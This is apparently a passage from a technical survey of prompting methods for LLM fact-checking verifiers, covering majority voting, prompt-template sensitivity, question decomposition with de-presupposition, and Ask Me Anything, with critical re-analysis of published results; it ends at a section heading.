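Voting became well known for its success on problems where wrong answers differ from each other. Researchers call the method self-consistency when the model reasons afresh before each answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 40 votes raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The right number can win the vote even if the model finds it 30% of the time, as long as the wrong numbers vary enough. With two labels, all the wrong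 verdicts are the same, so a verifier that is right 30% of the time would be right 22% of the time with three votes and 8% with eleven.

Voting can select the wrong answer even when there are more than two options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Its two proposed early warnings, the agreement among a few samples and the spread of the model's token probabilities, could not identify the problems on which voting would help.

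The business hypotheses show that voting may improve accuracy only a little. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of them and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. Another 9.2% received between four and nine right answers. Even if the vote had been right on all of those, accuracy would have been about 82%, compared with 80% for a single answer. The larger problem was that the model tended to answer "true", and it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the studies had failed to support. In the earlier experiment on health claims, Claude Opus 4.7 was also consistently wrong about many claims, and voting can't correct consistent errors.

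Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, compared voting with a single answer on AI-written news. They had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write news stories that contained errors, then extracted 1,337 checkable claims by hand. Both models judged each claim from memory, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 1, with the majority of the five answers taken as the verdict. The table combines the results for both models' stories and counts a verdict as right even if the explanation was missing or wrong.

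| Verifier | Method | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One answer, temperature 0 | 755 | 42 | 540 |
| GPT-4o | Majority of five, temperature 1 | 743 | 54 | 540 |
| GLM-4 | One answer, temperature 0 | 624 | 27 | 686 |
| GLM-4 | Majority of five, temperature 1 | 626 | 43 | 668 |

Taking five votes required five times as many requests as taking one answer and brought no clear gain, and wrong verdicts rose slightly for both models. The comparison also changed the temperature, so voting may have offset some harm from the higher setting. The totals don't show how many individual verdicts changed. But most failures were missing verdicts, and voting can't supply facts the model lacks. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o search results for the 697 claims from its own stories, it returned a verdict on far more of them. Right verdicts with a sound explanation or none rose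 from 344 to 482, and wrong verdicts rose from 33 to 92.

Multiple-choice tests suggest that voting repairs such damage. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question ten times at several temperatures. The table shows three of the models. A question counts as steady if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. The last column totals the questions on which the right answer was the most common or tied for most common.

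| Model | Temperature | Steady questions | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 11% | 43% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 81% | 80% |

The largest gain from voting was 14 points, for Llama-3-8B, a model without instruction training, at a temperature of 1. But ten votes at that temperature were still slightly less accurate than one answer at 0.3, so lowering the temperature, where the provider allows it, is worth trying before paying for votes. The largest model gained nothing, and at a temperature of 1 it was consistently wrong on 16% of questions. These models answered with a letter without reasoning first, so a verifier that does reason first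 could vary more.

Repeated runs can still be useful as a warning, because disagreement between them is a good reason to look for more evidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) proposes a fact-checker that measures the model's certainty and the consistency of its reasoning, then uses both to choose how to verify the claim. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, as GPT-5 mini's unanimous errors (13.9%) show.

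### What voting across prompts adds

Repeating a request under one prompt template recovers the usual verdict for that template, so it can't remove an error that the template causes. In an early example, *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B judge whether a chatbot's answers to 100 questions were true, given a reference answer for each. At temperature zero, the judges' verdicts stayed the same over five repeats, although their explanations varied. But switching from the original prompt to a freer one changed 18% of Mistral's verdicts. A vote over the five repeats of the original prompt would have been unanimous and wouldn't have revealed this.

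The experiment compared three alternative prompts. The open prompt dropped the request for an explanation and did not restrict how the judge reasoned. The detailed prompt defined what counts as true, and the closed prompt allowed only "True" or "False" as an answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with the majority of three human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Prompt | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Majority of the three judges |
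|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a brief explanation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Open | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Detailed | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Closed | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The closed format did better than the open one with every judge, but it didn't clearly improve on the original prompt, which also asked for "True" or "False". With 100 answers, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models are also old. Still, the result is consistent with the argument for stating the permitted labels clearly.

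*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested the limits of voting under one prompt more directly. Yagubyan gave both judges ten of the tasks, 20 times under each of two prompts with the same meaning. The majority verdicts from the 20 trials differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and judge, or 25%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because on a task with a flip rate of 45%, two sets of 20 trials under the same prompt would have different majorities about 40% of the time. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so it changed the procedure as well as the wording.

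Voting across prompts helps when the templates fail on different claims. In the earlier example, two templates are each right on 80 claims out of 100 and fail on different ones. If a third template fails on yet another 20, at least two of the three are right on every claim, so the majority is right on all 100. If all three fail on the same 20 claims, the majority is right on 80, no better than any one template. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 90. Templates for the same model probably share many errors because they all rely on the same knowledge and reading ability, so the real gain should be smaller than with independent errors.

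Voting also helps little when templates differ mainly in strictness. Suppose a strict template accepts 40 claims, a moderate one accepts those and 15 more, and a lenient one accepts all of those and another 15. The claims accepted by at least two templates are exactly the 55 that the moderate template accepts, so a majority vote reproduces its verdicts. This protects a developer who might otherwise have picked an extreme template, but it can't correct a set of templates that leans toward "supported" as a whole. Votes can also be weighted. The prompting method Ask Me Anything does this with weak supervision, which estimates how reliable each prompt is without labeled answers.

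Different models may share fewer errors than one model given different prompts. Badshah and Sajjad also combined the verdicts of their three judges by majority vote in nine tests, one for each pairing of three chatbots with three sets of questions. In eight tests, the majority agreed with the human annotators more closely than the average single judge did, and in the ninth it did equally well. It beat the best single judge in only five, but a developer rarely knows in advance which judge will be best. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a similar system for news summaries. Each model rates how strongly the evidence contradicts a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system averages the ratings, which preserves information about close calls that a vote would discard.

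A developer who can make nine requests per claim could run one template nine times or nine equivalent templates once each. If run-to-run variance is similar for all the templates, both options average it over nine requests, but only the second also averages out differences between templates. The advantage depends on finding nine templates that are equally good and define support the same way, because the vote gives a poor template's verdict the same weight as a good one's.

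The same applies to question-based prompting. If a developer has an LLM write the questions once and reuses them in every run, the questions act like part of the template, and repeating the request any number of times won't reveal or correct a misleading one. Generating new questions for each run brings their variation into the vote, but it also makes single runs disagree more.

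## The direct test of question-based prompting on claim verification

Roy Dipta and Ferraro ran the most direct test of whether questions make verdicts more stable. They tested the same claims under three prompt templates, with and without questions, and repeated each test two or three times. Without questions, balanced accuracy differed by 5 to 7 points between the best and worst templates, and adding questions shrank this difference for every combination of dataset and model. But most of the improvement came from two lenient templates becoming stricter, and accuracy didn't become more stable across repeated runs.

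### From the claim to a list of questions

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, list words that often introduce one. "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone, and "Fred's sister" presupposes that Fred has a sister. When they asked Google the question in their title in January 2021, it answered "Thomas Edison", although Edison was not a linguist. They proposed that a question-answering system should extract a question's presuppositions, check each one against a document and report any that fail.

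Roy Dipta and Ferraro apply this idea to claim verification. Their example is the claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928", which must be false because the first Oscars were awarded in 1929. The method has three steps:

1. In the decomposition step, an LLM splits the claim into questions. Here it produces one, "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" This presupposes that there was an Oscar in 1928 and that a Bollywood movie won it, so it takes the whole claim for granted.
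2. In the de-presupposition step, the LLM rewrites each question. The new questions are whether there was an Oscar in 1928, whether any Bollywood movie won it if there was one, and which movie it was if one did.
3. In the final step, the verifier receives the claim, the evidence and the questions, and returns a verdict. The answer to the first question is no, so the claim is not supported.

The example explains the method well, but its presupposition doesn't affect the verdict. A verifier that didn't check whether there was an Oscar in 1928 would search for a Bollywood winner, find none and also return "not supported". An unchecked presupposition causes a wrong verdict only when the evidence seems to confirm the rest of the claim, for example if a document mentioned a Bollywood movie that won some other award in 1928. Roy Dipta and Ferraro wrote the Oscar questions into the de-presupposition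 prompt as an example, so they illustrate the intended output rather than what the models produced.

The decomposition prompt probably creates many of the presuppositions that the second step has to remove. Its six worked examples are adapted from the prompt that Kamoi and colleagues used to split claims into statements. Of their 23 questions, 21 are open questions such as "When was the parkway opened?" That question presupposes that the parkway opened and leaves out the date in the claim (2001), which the verifier needs to check. The other two are yes-or-no questions that restate part of the claim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro didn't test a prompt with only yes-or-no questions, which might have made much of the second step unnecessary.

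The paper prints the questions for two real claims, and neither list looks like the Oscar example. In one case, three questions grew to 12, and in the other, five grew to 20. Both lists still contain all the original questions, with their presuppositions. The order is also scrambled, so a follow-up that begins "If so" can come eight places before the question it seems to depend on. The verifier's reasoning on the first claim follows this order, so the scrambling was in its input and isn't a printing error. If these lists are typical, the full method differs from plain decomposition mainly in giving the verifier about four times as many questions.

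### Data, models and templates

The experiment used four sets of claims. The table gives their size and the average length of the claims and evidence in words.

| Dataset | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Words per claim | Words of evidence | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI | 1,111 | 3,962 | 34 | 187 | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B |
| BioNLI-300 | 150 | 150 | 35 | 185 | o4-mini, QwQ-32B |
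| WiCE | 111 | 247 | 24 | 1,316 | o4-mini, QwQ-32B |
| FEVER | 3,305 | 3,300 | 8 | 305 | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B |

(Roy Dipta and Ferraro list the two classes the other way round for BioNLI and WiCE, but their results fit only the numbers above. For instance, they report a recall of 82.88% on supported WiCE claims, which is 92 out of 111 and can't come from any whole number out of 247. The dataset statistics in *MiniCheck* also put the unsupported share of WiCE at 69%.)

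All three verifiers are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B are openly available models from Alibaba. In the tests below, each model wrote its own questions. BioNLI-300 is a random sample from BioNLI with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Using a sample kept down the cost of running o4-mini.

Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) built the *BioNLI* dataset from biomedical abstracts that end with a conclusion. The conclusion is the supported claim, and the rest of the abstract is the evidence. They produced unsupported claims automatically by swapping the names of two chemicals, negating a verb, changing a number or having a language model write a false conclusion. For example, one abstract reports experiments on how yeast cells get rid of uracil and concludes that a proton gradient probably doesn't drive the process.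 In the altered version, the gradient helps.

Some of BioNLI's labels are doubtful. Two experts checked 50 of the conclusions written by a model and judged 86% of them truly unsupported. A real conclusion can also go beyond what the abstract reports. In one failure that Roy Dipta and Ferraro show, the claim attributes a hormonal disorder to a mutation that acts in the anterior pituitary gland. The verifier answered "not supported" on the grounds that the abstract doesn't mention where the mutation acts. This counts as an error in BioNLI because the conclusion is real, but if the verifier was right about the abstract, a careful human might well agree with its verdict.

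The three templates set different standards for support:

- The MiniCheck prompt, adapted from the one in *MiniCheck*, counts a claim as supported only if the document backs all the information in it. The reply is a bare label.
- SG1 (short for "structured guidance") requires a judgment on whether the evidence "would likely support" the claim. It allows the model to use previous knowledge when the evidence is silent.
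- SG2 also has the "likely" wording, but not the permission to use previous knowledge. Its definition of "supported" is circular: the claim is supported by the evidence.

SG1 and SG2 both require a short explanation before the label, in JSON format. Roy Dipta and Ferraro wrote these two themselves and refined them on BioNLI validation data. They used the default temperature and ran each experiment three times, except those with o4-mini, the full BioNLI set or FEVER, which they ran twice.

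### The spread across templates

Roy Dipta and Ferraro report the average balanced accuracy for each template. Each spread in the table is the highest of the three averages minus the lowest, in percentage points. Each average comes from only two or three runs.

| Dataset and verifier | No questions | Decomposition only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, Qwen3-32B | 4.80 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| BioNLI, QwQ-32B | 5.24 | 1.47 | 1.75 |
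| BioNLI-300, o4-mini | 6.00 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| BioNLI-300, QwQ-32B | 4.89 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| WiCE, o4-mini | 4.87 | 0.77 | 2.20 |
| WiCE, QwQ-32B | 7.29 | 3.49 | 5.83 |

Decomposition narrowed the spread in all six cases, from an average of 5.5 points to 1.5. Adding de-presupposition widened it again in five of the six, to an average of 2.5. The full method still had a smaller spread than prompting without questions in every case, although it reduced the spread by only a fifth for QwQ-32B on WiCE.

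Suppose the three templates were equally good and, for any two of them, one was right and the other wrong on 10% of claims. Chance alone would then produce an average spread of about 2 points on BioNLI-300 or WiCE and 0.6 points on the full BioNLI set. The spreads without questions are far larger, and the two results on the full set are the best evidence that the narrowing is not just chance. On the smaller sets, o4-mini's spreads of 0.50 and 0.77 are smaller than chance would usually produce, so they were partly luck.

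The evidence that de-presupposition widens the spread is much weaker. If the step had no effect, the spread would still widen in at least five of six cases about one time in nine. The six cases also overlap, because BioNLI-300 is part of BioNLI. But none of these figures support the explanation in the paper's title, that removing presuppositions steadies the results.

SG1 and SG2 are the two most similar templates, so the gap between them comes closest to measuring the effect of rewording alone. That gap averaged 1.7 points without questions, 0.6 with decomposition and 1.4 with the full method. Most of the spread in the table therefore comes from the difference between the MiniCheck prompt and the other two.

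### Lenient templates become stricter

Recall on each class explains why the spread narrowed. The table shows o4-mini's recall on BioNLI-300 in percent, first for supported claims and then for unsupported claims.

| Template | No questions | Decomposition only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG1 | 86.7 / 50.0 | 83.3 / 60.0 | 82.3 / 63.7 |
| SG2 | 87.3 / 54.3 | 85.7 / 57.0 | 85.0 / 64.7 |
| MiniCheck | 74.0 / 74.7 | 79.0 / 64.7 | 79.0 / 70.3 |

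Without questions, the verifier accepted about half of the unsupported claims under SG1 and SG2, as one would expect, since these templates only require the evidence to make support likely. With questions, it rejected more of the unsupported claims but also wrongly rejected a few more supported ones. The same happened with the other models. On WiCE, for example, the full method under SG1 raised QwQ-32B's recall on unsupported claims from 55% to 69% and lowered its recall on supported claims from 92% to 83%. The list of questions probably works as a reminder that each part of a claim needs evidence, which the MiniCheck prompt already states.

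For o4-mini on BioNLI-300, questions had the opposite effect under the MiniCheck prompt and made the verifier more lenient. With decomposition, recall on unsupported claims fell by 10 points and recall on supported claims rose by 5, so balanced accuracy fell from 74.33% to 71.83%. Scores for the other two templates rose, which narrowed the spread to half a point. A developer who had started with the MiniCheck prompt, the best of the three templates, would have ended up with a less accurate verifier. The 2.5-point drop amounts to seven or eight claims out of 300 and could be chance, since a single balanced accuracy on this set has a standard error of about that size. The full method brought the score back to 74.67%.

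Balanced accuracy also makes the templates look more alike than they are. With decomposition, o4-mini's balanced accuracy on BioNLI-300 varies by at most half a point across templates, but the model catches 57% of unsupported claims under SG2 and 65% under the MiniCheck prompt. Averaged over the six cases, the gap in recall on unsupported claims between the strictest and most lenient templates fell from 21 points to 8 with decomposition and 9 with the full method. On supported claims, it fell from 10 points to 5 with either method. A user would still notice the remaining gap on unsupported claims.

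The de-presupposition step moved verdicts a little further toward "not supported" than decomposition alone, raising recall on unsupported claims by 1.8 points on average and lowering recall on supported claims by 0.4. Later work suggests that this shift could lead verifiers to reject too many true claims. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, had language models judge whether presuppositions taken from artificially generated questions were true or false. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% to 98% of the false presuppositions, depending on the evidence and settings, but accepted only 13% to 33% of the true ones. On simple factual questions, it accepted 51% to 76% of the true ones.

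Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't confirm. They estimate that only about 13% of real questions contain a false presupposition, so a method that checks for them can easily do more harm than good. Roy Dipta and Ferraro saw nothing so drastic. With their full method, recall on supported claims never fell below 79%. Their verifier only uses the questions as guidance and doesn't have to reject a claim because one presupposition lacks proof. But a developer checking mostly supported claims should watch that recall, because even a small drop would mean many wrong verdicts.

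### Adding questions or choosing a better template

The full method raised balanced accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset, verifier and template, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the template. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the six pairs of dataset and verifier.

| Change | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Replace SG1 or SG2 with the MiniCheck prompt, no questions | 4.6 | 2.2 to 7.3 |
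| Add the full method to SG1 or SG2 | 4.0 | 2.7 to 6.6 |
| Add decomposition only to SG1 or SG2 | 3.5 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Add the full method to the MiniCheck prompt | 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Add decomposition only to the MiniCheck prompt | 0.0 | −2.5 to 1.0 |

Switching to the MiniCheck prompt gave a slightly larger gain than adding questions to the other templates, and it needs no extra requests. Decomposition adds a second request per claim, and the full method also rewrites each question separately, so a claim with three questions takes five requests. The MiniCheck prompt without questions was more accurate than SG1 or SG2 with the full method in 7 of 12 comparisons, including all four on WiCE.

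This comparison assumes the developer knows which template is best. A developer with no labeled claims can't tell, and might have picked SG1. Questions reduce the harm from a bad pick, since the full method raised the worst template's accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on the dataset and verifier. But a developer who can label a few hundred claims should compare templates first. Combining the MiniCheck prompt with the full method gave the highest score in five of the six cases, so the two remedies also work together, though the second adds much less than the first.

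The largest improvements that Roy Dipta and Ferraro advertise come from the weaker templates. Their conference poster reports a gain of 5.39 points on scientific claims, which is QwQ-32B's result on BioNLI under SG1. Under the MiniCheck prompt, the same verifier gained 0.74 points on the same claims. The poster also reports a cut in variance between prompts from 6% to 1%. The closest match to that figure is o4-mini on BioNLI-300, where the full method reduced the spread from 6.0 points to 1.8.

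### Repeated runs

The standard deviations across runs provide no evidence that question-based prompting makes a verifier more consistent when the same request is repeated. The table lists the published figures in percentage points of balanced accuracy, with the value for no questions before the arrow and the value for the full method after it.

| Dataset and verifier | SG1 | SG2 | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
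| BioNLI, Qwen3-32B | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.16 | 0.28 → 0.10 |
| BioNLI, QwQ-32B | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| BioNLI-300, o4-mini | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.17 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.33 |
| BioNLI-300, QwQ-32B | 0.68 → 2.18 | 0.42 → 1.40 | 0.98 → 1.10 |
| WiCE, o4-mini | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.00 → 1.46 | 0.00 → 0.40 |
| WiCE, QwQ-32B | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.27 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.62 |

The standard deviation rose in 14 of the 18 comparisons, which would fit the concern that having an LLM write new questions for each run adds variation. But a standard deviation from two or three runs is so imprecise that no comparison with two nonzero values is significant by itself.

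The deviations of zero are also suspicious. In five of o4-mini's six tests without questions, both runs gave exactly the same recall on supported claims and on unsupported ones. A model that samples its answers at random would rarely do this even once, and o4-mini's results always varied somewhere when it had the full set of questions. Perhaps these baselines come from a single run or from stored responses. Without them, the deviation rose in 9 of 13 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance.

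The published standard deviations are also somewhat too small. They match a formula that divides by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one, which gives a value 29% below the usual estimate for two runs and 18% below it for three. The understatement is the same with and without questions, so it doesn't change which deviation is larger.

More importantly, Roy Dipta and Ferraro report no flip rates, so their results don't reveal verdict changes that cancel out in the average, either across runs or across templates. Questions brought the average accuracy of three templates closer together, but we can't tell how many claims received the same verdict under all three, which is what matters to someone checking one claim.

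### Answering the questions first

One variant of the method adds a step that answers the questions and passes the answers to the verifier. The table gives o4-mini's balanced accuracy on BioNLI-300 with and without this step.

| Template | Decomposition only | Decomposition with answers | Full method | Full method with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG1 | 71.67 | 69.83 | 73.00 | 73.33 |
| SG2 | 71.33 | 69.67 | 74.83 | 71.67 |
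| MiniCheck | 71.83 | 71.33 | 74.67 | 73.50 |

Including answers lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, and by 1.3 points on average across all six. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suggest that wrong answers mislead the verifier, and that writing a question is easier than answering it from a long document. This is plausible, but most of the differences are small for a sample of 300 claims. The poster's example is SG2, which had the largest drop, from 75% without answers to 71% with them.

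The answer step didn't make the templates agree more closely either. With the full method, the spread between templates was 1.83 points with or without answers. With decomposition alone, adding answers raised it from 0.50 to 1.66 points.

### Do the questions cover the claim?

Questions can only guide the verifier if they ask about the parts of the claim that might be wrong. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested how much of each claim the questions covered on WiCE, where each claim comes with a list of the smaller statements it contains. They had Qwen3-32B judge whether the questions, alone or together, would be enough to check each statement. The questions covered 89% of the statements when o4-mini wrote them and 87% when QwQ-32B did.

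WiCE claims contain three statements on average. If each has an 89% chance of being covered, and misses are independent, the questions would cover everything in only about 70% of claims. The share would be higher if misses cluster in difficult claims, as they probably do. By comparison, human workers who checked Kamoi and colleagues' original method, which splits claims into statements, found that it covered everything in 92% of claims. The verifier can still check a statement that no question covers, because it also sees the full claim, but the questions could draw its attention away from that statement.

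Coverage also measures only part of what the method is meant to do. An open question such as "When was the parkway opened?" counts as covering the date even if it presupposes something false. A language model made all the coverage judgments, and no human checked them.

### No gain on simple claims

FEVER claims average eight words, as in "Hearts is a musical composition by Minogue", so there is little to decompose. Balanced accuracy was 0.1 to 0.4 points lower with the full method than without questions in five of six comparisons, and unchanged in the sixth. The poster wrongly describes this as an improvement of 0 to 0.5 points. The differences are too small to matter in practice.

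Roy Dipta and Ferraro conclude that the method helps only with complex claims. The FEVER results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that neither accuracy nor stability had much room to improve. The verifiers were already right about 95% of the time without questions, and the spread across the three templates was only 0.2 points. When the evidence clearly confirms or contradicts a short claim, it makes little difference whether the template requires likely or full support.

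Complexity is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the other datasets. De-presupposition scored an average of 1.2 points higher than plain decomposition on the two BioNLI sets, but 0.4 points lower on WiCE. Roy Dipta and Ferraro attribute this to WiCE being simpler. Yet WiCE's evidence is seven times as long as BioNLI's, and Kamoi and colleagues judged that 68% of a sample of its claims required inference, compared with 24% for FEVER. More than half of the gain from de-presupposition, summed over all 18 comparisons, came from o4-mini on BioNLI-300, so the pattern may reflect one model's results on one small sample as much as the type of claim.

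### What the experiment can and can't explain

Roy Dipta and Ferraro's explanation is that questions structure the model's reasoning and keep it from overthinking. In their example, the claim is that a hockey player named Rowney made his National Hockey League debut on January 31, 2017, and the evidence is an article published on February 1. Without questions, Qwen3-32B focused too much on the publication date and judged the claim's date wrong. With questions that asked first whether Rowney had a debut and then when it took place, the verifier identified the right day.

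This explanation is worth taking seriously because the method needs no training and improved on the baseline every time outside FEVER, under quite different templates. But the verifier in the Rowney example wrongly rejected a supported claim, whereas the gains under SG1 and SG2 came mostly from catching unsupported claims. Under these two templates, recall on supported claims was usually slightly better without questions, so preventing this kind of overthinking can't be the main reason that questions helped there. Questions might also prevent careless acceptance, but that would be closer to checking more thoroughly than to thinking less.

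The templates also differ in output format, section order and definition of support, so the experiment can't show that wording caused the original spread. It covers only three templates, and two of them come from the same authors. Roy Dipta and Ferraro acknowledge that cost kept them from trying other prompting methods.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro also never varied the prompts used to write and rewrite the questions. All three templates in a comparison relied on the same two prompts for this, which would tend to make the results more alike. A different question-writing prompt might produce stricter or more lenient verdicts under all three templates, and this experiment would not detect it. The method may therefore have moved some of the sensitivity to the question-writing step, where they did not measure it. It is also unclear whether the question writer received the evidence. They write that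 it received both the claim and the evidence, but the prompt they print has a place only for the claim.

No one checked whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions, either. Roy Dipta and Ferraro list this as a limitation and cite the size of the dataset, although a sample of 50 lists would have been enough for a rough estimate. Both lists they print still contain the original questions, so neither is free of presuppositions. The comparison between decomposition and the full method therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing presuppositions. Any difference could come from the extra questions, the scrambled order or the more skeptical tone of questions like "Does DM exist?" (DM is the disease in the claim).

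Verifiers are probably more likely to skip questions as the list grows. In the failure about the pituitary gland, the verifier skipped at least ten of the 20 questions.

The most useful missing comparison is with a clearer template. Pecher and colleagues trace much of the prompt sensitivity in text classification to prompts that don't specify the task well enough, and they found that adding worked examples reduced it most consistently. SG1 and SG2 do not specify how much of a claim the evidence has to support, and the questions may simply have supplied that missing detail. Adding the MiniCheck definition of support to both templates, without any questions, would test this with only one extra sentence in each.

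## Question and checklist prompts in other judging tasks

The idea that questions make LLMs more reliable predates Roy Dipta and Ferraro's experiment. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) raised a small model's accuracy on one task from 22% to 83% by turning statements into questions. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced ratings with checklists of yes-or-no questions and reported that agreement between different models rose by 0.45. Neither team tested whether questions keep a judgment the same when someone rewords the prompt or repeats the request.

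### Ask Me Anything

The main experiments used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. To get a judgment from such a model, researchers often ended the prompt with a fixed choice, such as "True, False, or Neither?" Arora and colleagues replaced this with three steps:

1. In the question step, the model sees a few worked examples and turns the statement into a question. "John went to the park" becomes "Did John go to the park?"
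2. In the answer step, the model answers the question from a passage. If the passage mentions only that John invited Mark to watch *Jurassic Park* at a theater, the answer should be no.
3. A program converts the answer into a label. It repeats the first two steps with three to six pairs of prompts, which differ in their worked examples or style of question, and combines the labels in a weighted vote.

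This differs from claim decomposition because each pair of prompts usually produces one question about the whole statement. The label also follows directly from the answer, whereas the verdict of Roy Dipta and Ferraro's verifier may not depend on its questions.

The weights come from weak supervision, a technique that estimates each prompt's accuracy without any correct answers by looking at how often the prompts agree. In the simplest case, there are two labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and the prompts are better than chance and make their errors independently. Let $v_i$ be the vote of prompt $i$, and let $a_i$ be twice its accuracy minus 1. Then the average of $v_i v_j$ over many statements is $a_i a_j$, and three prompts are enough to solve for each accuracy:

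$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E[v_1 v_2]\,E[v_1 v_3]}{E[v_2 v_3]}}$$

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of statements, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The three averages are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so $a_1$ is 0.8 and prompt 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for prompt 2 and 60% for prompt 3. A simple majority of the three would be right 88% of the time, which is worse than prompt 1 alone. With the best weights, prompt 1's verdict outweighs the other two combined, so the result is right 90% of the time.

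Different prompts for the same model rarely produce independent errors, so the full method also detects prompts whose errors depend on each other and adjusts for that dependence.

### Question format and voting

The table shows GPT-J-6B's accuracy in percent with different formats, without voting. In CommitmentBank, the model has to decide whether a passage makes a statement true, false or neither. RTE is a similar task with two labels. In WSC, the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

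| Prompt format | CommitmentBank | RTE | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice | 22.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Fixed choice with calibration | 58.9 | 59.2 | not applicable |
| Fill in the blank | 48.2 | 62.5 | 56.0 |
| Question | 83.3 | 62.0 | 69.2 |

The 22% on CommitmentBank is lower than random guessing among three labels would give, because GPT-J never correctly answered "false" with a fixed-choice prompt, even after two worked examples of each label. With a question, its F1 score on that label was 92%. Calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain labels, recovered 37 of the 61 points without asking any questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from fixing a strong bias in the model's choice of label.

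Arora and colleagues suggest that questions work better because they resemble the model's training text. In a 2% sample of that text, they found 222 matches for fixed-choice patterns such as "true or false?", about 378,000 for yes-or-no questions and about 640,000 for questions beginning with words such as "who" or "when". This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on text with different proportions of these patterns.

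They also suggest that unequal word counts bias the model toward certain labels. That explanation fits less well, because "no" appeared 36 times as often as "yes" in the sample, while "true" appeared only 1.7 times as often as "false". If word counts were the main cause, yes-or-no questions should have produced the stronger bias.

The next table separates the effect of the format from the effect of voting. It gives accuracy in percent for the average single prompt, a simple majority and the weighted vote. (The WSC questions here are more precise than those in the previous table.)

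| Task | Original: single | Original: majority | Original: weighted | Questions: single | Questions: majority | Questions: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | 23.8 | 17.9 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| RTE | 53.5 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 75.1 |
| WSC | 46.2 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

On CommitmentBank, the question format accounted for nearly all of the gain. On RTE, the format added 8 points and the weighted vote added another 14. Most of those 14 points came from adjusting for dependent errors, since a weighted vote without the adjustment scored only 65.1%. Voting on the original prompts often left scores unchanged or lowered them, as expected when most of the prompts share the same bias.

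### Variance across wordings in Ask Me Anything

Arora and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied between prompts. In sets of five prompts, the best and worst differed by 12.1 points on average when only the worked examples changed, and by 9.6 points when the template changed too. But they don't compare these gaps between the fixed-choice and question formats, so we can't tell whether questions made accuracy less sensitive to wording. They also report standard deviations over five random seeds, nearly all close to zero, but only for the weighted vote on questions.

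The prompts shared many errors. When at least one of two prompts got an item wrong, both did about 40% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors were independent and each prompt were 60% accurate. This supports the earlier expectation that voting across templates helps less than it would with independent errors.

The question step can also introduce errors. In one printed example, the statement is that nothing in the passage reveals how good a legislator Daniel Zolnikov is, and the model turned it into a question about whether the passage contains such information. A correct answer of "no" would confirm the statement, but a program that converts "no" to "false" would reject it. One of the method's worked examples has the same problem because it turns "the test was not hard" into "Was the test hard?" Arora and colleagues found that the question step performed worst on long or complex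 sentences, which are common among claims people want checked.

### What instruction training changed

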